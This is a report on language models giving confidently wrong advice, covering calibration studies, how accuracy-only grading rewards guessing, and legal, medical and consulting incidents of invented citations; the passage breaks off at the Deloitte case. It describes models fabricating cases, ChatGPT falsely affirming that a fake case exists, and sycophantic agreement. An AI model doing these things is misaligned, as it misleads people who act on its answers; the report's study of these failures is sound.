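# Confident errors by language models used for advice, and how developers find and assess them

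## What a confident error is and why language models make them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are developers, and organisations that use a model in their own products or work are deployers. Lawyers now ask these systems about precedent, doctors about dosage and officials about policy, and members of the public ask about almost anything. A model serves as decision support when a person or organisation uses its answer to help make a decision. Some of its answers will be wrong, and readers may be unable to tell which ones from the way they are written.

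A confident error is a wrong answer or recommendation that is stated with more certainty than it warrants and that someone may act on. If a model gives the wrong filing deadline but tells the user to check it with the court, it has made an ordinary error, because it signaled that the date might be wrong. A model that misplaces a river in a short story hasn't made a confident error either, because nobody is relying on the story for the river's location.

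In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and expressed no doubt about any of them.

The condition about sureness needs the most care. Suppose a model gives an answer with 90% confidence and is wrong. If nine in ten of its answers at that confidence are right, its stated confidence was about right. A single wrong answer therefore shows that a model erred, but we can only show that it sounds too sure by checking how many of its answers are right across a large number of them. A flat statement with no number attached is easier to judge because it implies near certainty.

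### Neighbouring faults

People often call any such answer a hallucination. In the sense most useful for advice, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source. Some scholars use the word more broadly. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, for example, also counts logically inconsistent output. An early case comes from intensive care medicine, where doctors had published a believable ChatGPT summary of three medical studies. *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations* (Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler, 2023) pointed out that the summary was a complete fabrication. The model's training data stopped in September 2021 and held no studies from 2023. If the summary had carried a plain warning that the model had no access to those studies, it would still have been a hallucination, but hardly a confident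 error. A model can also make a confident error without hallucinating, for example by reading a firm's accounts accurately but recommending the wrong loan.

An outdated answer was once right, as when a saver asks for this year's pension contribution limit and gets last year's because the model's training data ended before the change. An answer with a dangerous omission may contain no false sentences. For example, a patient who has mentioned taking a blood thinner asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen, and the model gives the correct figure from the packet without mentioning the risk of bleeding.

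Sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistake. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the typical case, in which a researcher presents an interpretation and asks for criticism, but the model leans towards agreement and compounds the researcher's own bias. Each of these faults becomes a confident error when the reply expresses too little doubt and someone is about to act on it.

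### Calibration, and three things called confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 65% are right, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level.

Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, can be zero even when a model's stated confidence is unreliable. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on 100 answers and get 70 right, then state 60% on another 100 and get 80 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but each stated confidence is off by 20 points. Researchers therefore also report expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, weighting each band by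 its number of answers. In this example, the error is 20 points. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model knows the answers. A model that answers true-or-false questions by coin toss and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless.

The word "confidence" can mean at least three things. The first is the model's internal probability, the number it computes for each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to these numbers can see how much probability the model gives to "A" or "C". The second is the stated percentage, which the model generates as text when someone asks how sure it is. The third is tone, such as the difference between "the limit is" and "I believe the limit may be". Most users see only the tone. Expressed confidence includes both the stated percentage and the tone, and neither has to match the internal probability.

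Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared internal probabilities with stated percentages for GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though the stated percentages were often slightly better. The internal probabilities were generally higher. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of 5%, as people's do, while fewer than 1% of the internal probabilities fell on those multiples. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because they told the models to reason in writing first. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as the next letter is high regardless of whether C is a good answer.

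### Rare facts and next-word training

The best-known account of why these errors arise comes from Kalai and his co-authors, who worked at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They revised their 2025 preprint and published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

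Pretraining, the first stage, fits a model to an enormous body of text. It is tempting to blame falsehoods in that text for falsehoods in the output, and they do some of the damage. But the authors prove that a model would still make errors if every sentence in the training data were true. The proof goes by way of a simpler task. Imagine a sorter that receives statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random plausible errors, and has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can serve as this sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then ties the two tasks together:

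error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at that one cut-off. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ should be small too, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its next-word predictions, and training would already have made that improvement. That leaves the sorting error. No pattern separates a true birthday from a false one, so a model that has never seen the date sorts little better than chance and must often produce wrong dates.

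The authors derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. By the same reasoning, models should make fewer errors about a much-quoted statute than about a single trial-court ruling or one hospital's local protocol, though the theorem covers only an idealised world of random facts.

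The rarity of a fact is one of several causes of confident errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although this fact is not rare. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and represents single letters poorly. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably gave the correct answer, one.

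### Grading that rewards a guess

Pretraining explains why a raw model produces false birthdays, but not why the finished product still does after post-training, a second stage in which developers try to remove such faults. Kalai and colleagues find an explanation in the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while a model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying it doesn't know, has none. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded this way.

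Their remedy is a scoring rule with a stated threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. So answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under accuracy-only grading the same guess scores +0.6. (The preprint prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

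| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. The proposal's new parts are stating the penalty in the question itself and building it into the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, instead of adding another specialist test for hallucination.

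OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, it averages −0.51 per question and the newer model averages −0.04.

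A "hallucination rate" means little without its denominator. In the same figures, the newer model's errors make up 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it attempted, and 33% of those it either got wrong or declined to answer. All three denominators are in use.

### Objections to the argument

The scoring argument proves that guessing raises a model's score when grading counts only accuracy, but how much of a released model's guessing comes from that incentive is an empirical question. OpenAI's own table is evidence against a strong effect. The company released a model that abstains on half the questions and scores slightly lower on accuracy, even though the old scoreboards were still in place, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive when it wants to. However, the *Nature* version shows that abstaining more can also reduce correct answers. In its test, four leading models answered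 each SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed, which lowered both the error rate and the share of correct answers.

OpenAI disputes the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. Its preprint proves this with a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the program would answer too few questions to be useful as an adviser. The preprint also cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. That result does not establish how much useful coverage a model must give up for each error avoided, which is what a user wants to know.

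The scheme also suits advice less well than quiz questions. It classes each reply as right, wrong or abstained, but a page of legal or medical advice may contain twenty claims, some of them hedged and one wrong, and the wrong one may be decisive. Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete and that some errors are more serious than others. They say that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

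Models may also fail to follow a stated threshold for when to answer and when to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions, with the threshold given in the prompt. Adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the stricter threshold. Decisions also barely changed when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that the model had only to compare two numbers.

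These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial systems people consult, and Moon is a single independent researcher whose preprint has not yet been confirmed. According to Moon's summary, the larger models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a program that always abstains. Moon's result doesn't refute the claim about incentives, which concerns what developers would build if the scoreboards changed. It does suggest that a model that says "I don't know" more often may only be responding to the wording of the prompt, so developers need to check separately whether it declines the right questions.

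### Training on human preferences

Post-training can also encourage confident errors. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer confident wording, or the reward model scores it higher, the language model is rewarded for sounding confident whether or not its answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues that found this bias in reward models.

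Comparisons of models before and after post-training are consistent with that account. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. Post-training involves several steps, and this comparison can't show which of them increased the error. Moon narrowed this down by studying four model families whose developers published the intermediate stages. The gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions widened by 9.3 points between the version trained on example answers and the version trained on preferences, while accuracy hardly changed.

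In Moon's analysis, one uniform correction to each model's probabilities made calibration about as good as it was before preference training. The probabilities also still separated the model's better answers from its worse ones about as well as before. Preference training therefore seems to have stretched the probability scale without destroying the information about which answers were better. Both studies measured internal probabilities and did not measure tone. The same training could plausibly also make a model's prose sound surer, as the reward-model findings suggest.

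### Two measurements from 2026

Michael and colleagues registered their plan in advance and gave six sets of questions to eleven models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The sets covered general knowledge, science, logic, reading comprehension, detecting planted false answers, and a new task called LifeEval. Each model had to give a numerical probability that its answer was correct. Across all sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

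The nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. Most models were underconfident on the science and reading sets but overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. LifeEval isolates the effect of difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by much less than the true probability did. Psychologists have long known of this "hard-easy effect" in people. It is a worrying sign for advice, because people tend to seek advice on questions they find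 hard, and some of those will be hard for the model too.

The average also hides a difference between kinds of model. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the true figure of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5%, while the true figure was 52.8%. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are of limited use for judging the newest systems, for which developers publish separate evidence. The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had set no rule for scoring them.

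The second measurement compared models' confidence in an answer attributed to them with their confidence in the same answer attributed to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher on every measure when the answer was attributed to the model: 15.8 points higher on internal probability, 18.1 on a stated percentage, and 26.8 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". A check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found smaller gaps in the same direction, from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

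In the main experiment, the model's "own answer" was whichever answer the researchers placed in its turn. They tried all four options, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from labelling the answer as the model's. The two prompts also differed a little in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other). The researchers contrast the finding with sycophancy, which should have made the model more confident in the user's answer. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because sycophancy is a response to what a user appears to think, and the user in these prompts never claims to believe the answer.

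Someone taking advice may naturally ask the model in the same conversation whether it is sure, but that is where its reported confidence is most inflated. The paper recommends presenting the answer again as part of a user's message, which improved calibration but still left considerable overconfidence. The four options on each question are mutually exclusive, so a consistent set of confidences should sum to 100%. When the answers were attributed to the model, the sums ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When they were attributed to the user, the sums still ranged from about 135% to 243%.

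## Court records of invented and misdescribed legal authorities

The experiments described so far used questions that researchers chose. Court records show errors in answers that people relied on and that someone else had a reason to check. Lawyers cite authorities (earlier judgments, statutes and rules) with references so that others can look them up, and the other side gains if one turns out to be false. The judge can then demand an explanation, take sworn evidence and publish a written decision. Few other users of language models leave such a detailed public account of their mistakes.

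Some court filings get less checking than others, though. In *McCormick v. Texakoma Financial*, a Texas dispute over three phone calls, the defendant's lawyers told the court that the plaintiff's brief contained a fictitious case and fictitious quotations. National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!* describes the hearing, financial sanction and public reprimand that followed. Other applications have no opponent to check them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) concerns an insolvency application of a kind that English courts almost always decide without a hearing. A junior solicitor at the law firm Pinsent Masons had asked an AI tool what the legislation said, and it generated false text for "Insolvency Rule 12.37(5)". The error came to light because the judge, concerned about misleading statements in the firm's letters, ordered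 a hearing. The tool had apparently warned that its answer might be inaccurate, so this was hardly a confident error, but no one checked the answer properly.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what happened next from the filings, the lawyers' testimony and a record of one lawyer's prompts to ChatGPT.

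That lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue the point. The reply began with the caveat that the answer depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, then stated the conclusion he wanted without citing a case. He then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". These prompts implied that supporting cases existed, and ChatGPT responded with descriptions of invented ones.

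Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca reviewed the brief for style, read none of the cases, and filed it under his own name on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of those they could not find. The court also searched and could not find several of them. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

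Schwartz compiled the response from ChatGPT's output. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes from the chat record a request for the opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT's reply opened with "Certainly!" and closed with "I hope that helps!" On 25 April LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, six of which ChatGPT had made up.

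The *Varghese* opinion looked real, with a docket number, three named judges and citations in the usual form. But the docket number belonged to a different case, and one of the judges sits on a different appeals court. The case starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into one by a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Some of the cases the opinion cites do not exist, and others are real but irrelevant. Another fake opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", but Schwartz had always practised in state courts and was working on a federal bankruptcy question that was new to him.

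Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, told the news agency AFP that invented citations look convincing because legal citations always follow the same format, which a model can easily fill in with false details (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). This fits Kalai and his co-authors' account of rare facts, since the format is common in training data even when a particular ruling is not.

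Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. His first affidavit implied that this reassurance had misled him, but in a later declaration he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the answer was false. He also testified that he had looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and failed to find it. The exchange shows that ChatGPT confidently repeated the error when questioned, but it is poor evidence that the repetition caused the filing.

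Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that he also made them write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. Much of the penalty was therefore for what the lawyers did after the model's error became known.

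### A database of cases

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting decisions like Castel's in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. He says his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve fake citations. He excludes cases based only on an opponent's unsupported accusation, but includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

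The qualification about unconfirmed use is necessary because people also get citations wrong without AI. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* describes a notice in which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit told lawyers to check their filings and then cited the wrong rule. The court apparently dropped a digit, writing Rule 6 instead of Rule 46, and there is no evidence that AI was responsible. An invented judgment is much stronger evidence that someone used a language model than a wrong number is.

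Charlotin collects cases through referrals, targeted searches, and software that extracts and tags the details. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an ABA Journal profile published on 23 November, Robert (2026) put the total at 2,334 cases. Coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easiest to obtain. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October were American. Because coverage is uneven, that count is little evidence of whether American lawyers are more careless than others.

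### Did the number of cases fall in 2026?

The database grew quickly at first. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported a total of 129 cases in the spring of 2025. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026 alone, then 435 in the second quarter, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

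But part of the decline comes from delays in recording cases. The database gained 150 cases between Vaquill's figure for 10 October and Robert's for 23 November. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, which began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the added cases must have been decided earlier.

An earlier snapshot suggests a larger delay. On 17 May the database held 1,455 cases. The November total, minus the third and fourth quarters, includes 1,841 decisions dated before July, 386 more than the database held in May. If courts issued second-quarter decisions at an even rate, about 210 of those 386 came after 17 May, and the other 175 or so were older decisions that Charlotin had not yet recorded.

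This matters because the May snapshot came 47 days after the end of the first quarter, and Robert's article came 54 days after the end of the third. If half of those 175 late additions belonged to the first quarter, its count in May would have been about 374, almost the same as the third quarter's count in November. The split is not in the published totals, but someone could find it by comparing an old copy of Charlotin's downloadable files with a new one. The fourth-quarter count is the least complete. For now, the figures are better evidence that the rapid growth has stopped than that the number of cases has fallen.

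Better models could still explain why the number of known cases stopped growing, especially since more lawyers are using them. KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026) cites a State Bar of Texas survey showing that AI use among the state's attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. If use doubles and the number of known cases stays level, there are fewer known cases per user. However, the survey covers lawyers in only one state, and many of the people who file fake citations have no lawyer. Courts also rule months after the filings are made. Castel ruled almost four months after the *Mata* brief, so a decision from summer 2026 may well concern a model from the previous winter or earlier.

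More careful checking by lawyers would lower the count much as better models would, because invented cases deleted before filing never reach the court. Courts have encouraged checking with fines and with rules that require lawyers to verify citations. Some of the newest rules came too late to explain the summer figures, because those of the Texas Supreme Court were due to take effect on 1 October 2026 and the federal Tenth Circuit plans to start its own in January 2027. Some lawyers also check poorly. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, described in The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

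The errors may also be getting harder to see. An article in Texas Lawyer on 16 November, to which Robert links, raises this possibility in its title, and Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported a similar warning in October. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but noticing that a brief misdescribes a real case requires someone to read the case and understand the argument. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more, fewer errors would be discovered even if just as many briefs misled the court. Counting each type of error by quarter would help test this, but would miss misdescriptions that nobody noticed.

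Charlotin does not think the problem is large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert, even though he sells a reference checker that detects hallucinations and so has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. His view is reasonable as a judgment about known cases, since a few thousand is a small number beside the millions of lawsuits that courts handle. But his total leaves out every false authority that opponents and judges missed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. We therefore can't use it to calculate an error rate or to estimate how likely a chatbot's next citation is to be false.

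### Kinds of error, and who makes them

LawDistrict, a company that sells legal document templates online, analysed 3,609 documented errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises the findings. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. These are percentages of errors, not filings, so a brief with twenty invented cases counts twenty times. The easiest errors to detect are likely to be overrepresented, so the true share of misrepresented cases could be well above 26%.

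People without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the American cases, which suggests that they run a particular risk. A lawyer can look up a citation in a paid database and may recognise an odd argument, while someone who uses a free chatbot because they have no lawyer may be able to do neither. The figure doesn't show that people without a lawyer are more likely than lawyers to file a false citation, because we would also need to know how many of them use AI.

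LawDistrict also projected 1,200 to 1,300 American cases for all of 2026. There were 574 in the first half, so reaching that total would require more cases in the second half. The worldwide quarterly counts so far show no sign of such an increase, even allowing for late additions.

Courts have responded very differently to similar errors. LawDistrict puts recorded fines at more than $1.15 million, and National Law Review reports that a single matter has cost more than $100,000. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for unverified AI-generated briefing and for not being candid about it. KSAT reported that a Texas appeals court issued a warning after finding that four of the eight cases in a Miami lawyer's appeal appeared to be AI inventions. In June 2025, English judges dealt with a £90 million lawsuit in which a lawyer had cited 18 non-existent cases. The Independent's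 *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports that the client had found them with public AI tools and that his solicitor had relied on the client's research. The judges referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that the worst instances of such conduct could amount to a crime.

The size of a sanction is therefore a poor measure of how serious the model's error was. Judges also consider how carefully the lawyer checked and how honestly the lawyer answered their questions. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinated citations because they are right on the merits.

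### A judge's order and a prosecutor's precedent

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case, quoted words that the law does not contain, and mentioned declarations from people who did not exist or had never taken part.

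The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order two days later, and he replaced it the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) relayed a newspaper's finding that the replacement still cited a 1974 appeals court ruling that does not appear to exist. Wingate gave no explanation at the time. In October 2025 he told a US senator that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. He called posting the draft "a lapse in human oversight".

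Wingate also issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the replacement order, including its false citation. The state appealed, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. According to a passage of the Fifth Circuit's opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary on the case, the false citation came to light at oral argument. The court had scheduled that hearing for 31 August 2026, more than a year after the newspaper report.

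On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, records Wingate's defence that the errors were "clerical" and did not affect his reasoning. Longer extracts in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show that the appeals judges rejected this defence because Wingate had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. They also found that he had misread the law and barely considered the state's arguments, so the reversal was not solely the result of a model's mistake. The case does show that a confident error can pass through a judge's office into an order that binds a state government. Dechert also mentions an Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT for research and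 issuing an order that cited two non-existent cases.

In the English case, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, decided to prosecute a boy who was 11 when he allegedly raped his younger sister. His lawyers challenged the decision in the High Court. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court*, relaying a November report in The Guardian, says that a senior prosecutor defended the decision by citing in detail "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529", a ruling that does not exist. In October she admitted the error and said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier. Two judges found this explanation unsatisfactory but held that the false citation had not affected the outcome.

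The error probably came from an AI-generated summary that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a chatbot. A staff policy on using AI tools can easily fail to cover this, because the user may think they are only searching the internet. The CPS already required human review of AI output, and after the case it reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

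It was the second such case for the CPS in 2026. In the first, over two extraditions to Romania, the CPS cited two non-existent authorities in its grounds for opposing the appeals, and a junior barrister copied them into another document. According to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026), the court had that document when it considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed, but nobody identified the false authorities. The later written argument dropped them without explanation. The CPS blamed a human failure to verify, and found no similar problems when it checked nearly 80 other cases that the same lawyer had handled. It also had to apologise twice. Law Gazette reports that the CPS first credited the appellants' lawyers with finding the error, when its own junior barrister had independently raised it shortly before they did.

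A check of one lawyer's past cases was a rare search for unnoticed errors. It covered only one person, chosen because of a known mistake, so it cannot show how common such errors are across the CPS. Matthew Lee, a lawyer who keeps a register of these errors in the UK, counted 101 confirmed, likely and disputed entries after the second CPS case. He warned that the real number may be higher because many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

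### Missing details about the models

Court records contain much less information about the model than about the person who used it. American federal rules require whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable check of its contents, so a judge can usually decide on a sanction without knowing which program produced the error. Sometimes the filer cannot or will not identify the source of the error. The lawyer in the Texakoma case said she could not be certain that anyone had used AI, because the clerk who wrote the draft had left her firm. In an English housing case from 2025, a barrister who had cited five fake cases denied using AI but gave the court no coherent explanation of where they came from. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the developer in the Romanian extradition case only as "large language model developers".

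When the record names a product, it is most often ChatGPT. A popular product will appear in more cases than a little-used one even if both make errors equally often. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable, but that comparison needs usage figures, which the database lacks. Outside tests of legal research tools provide better evidence. A product name also doesn't show which model was used. Castel's findings refer only to "ChatGPT", a name that OpenAI has kept through several generations of models, and Perplexity has offered models from more than one developer. This makes Charlotin's explanation for the 2026 figures hard to test, because we cannot compare old models with new ones if the entries don't identify them.

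His table has a column for the AI tool but not for its version or for whether anyone reported the error to the developer. Castel's detailed findings do not mention any report to OpenAI either. A developer could find many of these judgments itself, but its engineers would need the prompt, the date and the model version to reproduce the error, not just a false case name. *Mata* is unusual because Schwartz's prompts and ChatGPT's replies became a court exhibit.

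## Press investigations and case reports from medicine, consulting and government

Outside court, usually nobody can order a user to hand over a conversation with a model, so journalists, doctors and official investigators rely on what the user remembers, what ended up in a document and what the organisation involved admits. In a 2025 poisoning case, those sources lacked the most important evidence, which was what the model had told the patient.

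### A substitute for table salt

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department hallucinating and convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with 0.9 to 7.3 in healthy people. He had bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, which has been uncommon for decades, and spent three weeks in hospital.

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a medical journal in August 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a patient they treated who had psychosis. Once it was under control, he told them that he had read about the dangers of too much table salt (sodium chloride) and had wanted to cut it out of his diet. For three months he had replaced it with sodium bromide bought online, "after consultation with ChatGPT", according to the report's key sentence, which 404 Media quotes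 in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

What ChatGPT told him is unknown. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a press account of the case, the doctors never got access to his chat logs and could say only that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. His exact question matters because bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning and pool-treatment products, so the same reply could be correct for someone asking about chemistry and dangerous for someone asking about food. If he mentioned his diet and ChatGPT recommended bromide without a warning, it made a confident error that put him in hospital. If he asked only what can replace chloride, the reply may have contained no false statement, and the fault would lie in what it left out.

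Some headline writers ignored this uncertainty. The New York Post wrote of "dangerous ChatGPT advice", and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised this as sensationalising a less dramatic journal article. OpenAI released the versions the doctors named, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 2022 and 2023, so the case is weak evidence of what a current model would answer.

When Live Science contacted OpenAI for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms of service and said that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. A later article, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, quotes terms instructing users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to exercise "independent professional judgment" in decisions about a patient, which is reasonable advice for a doctor but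 not for a patient like this man.

### Invented research in paid advice

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The review came out on 4 July 2025 and identified widespread problems with the system, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

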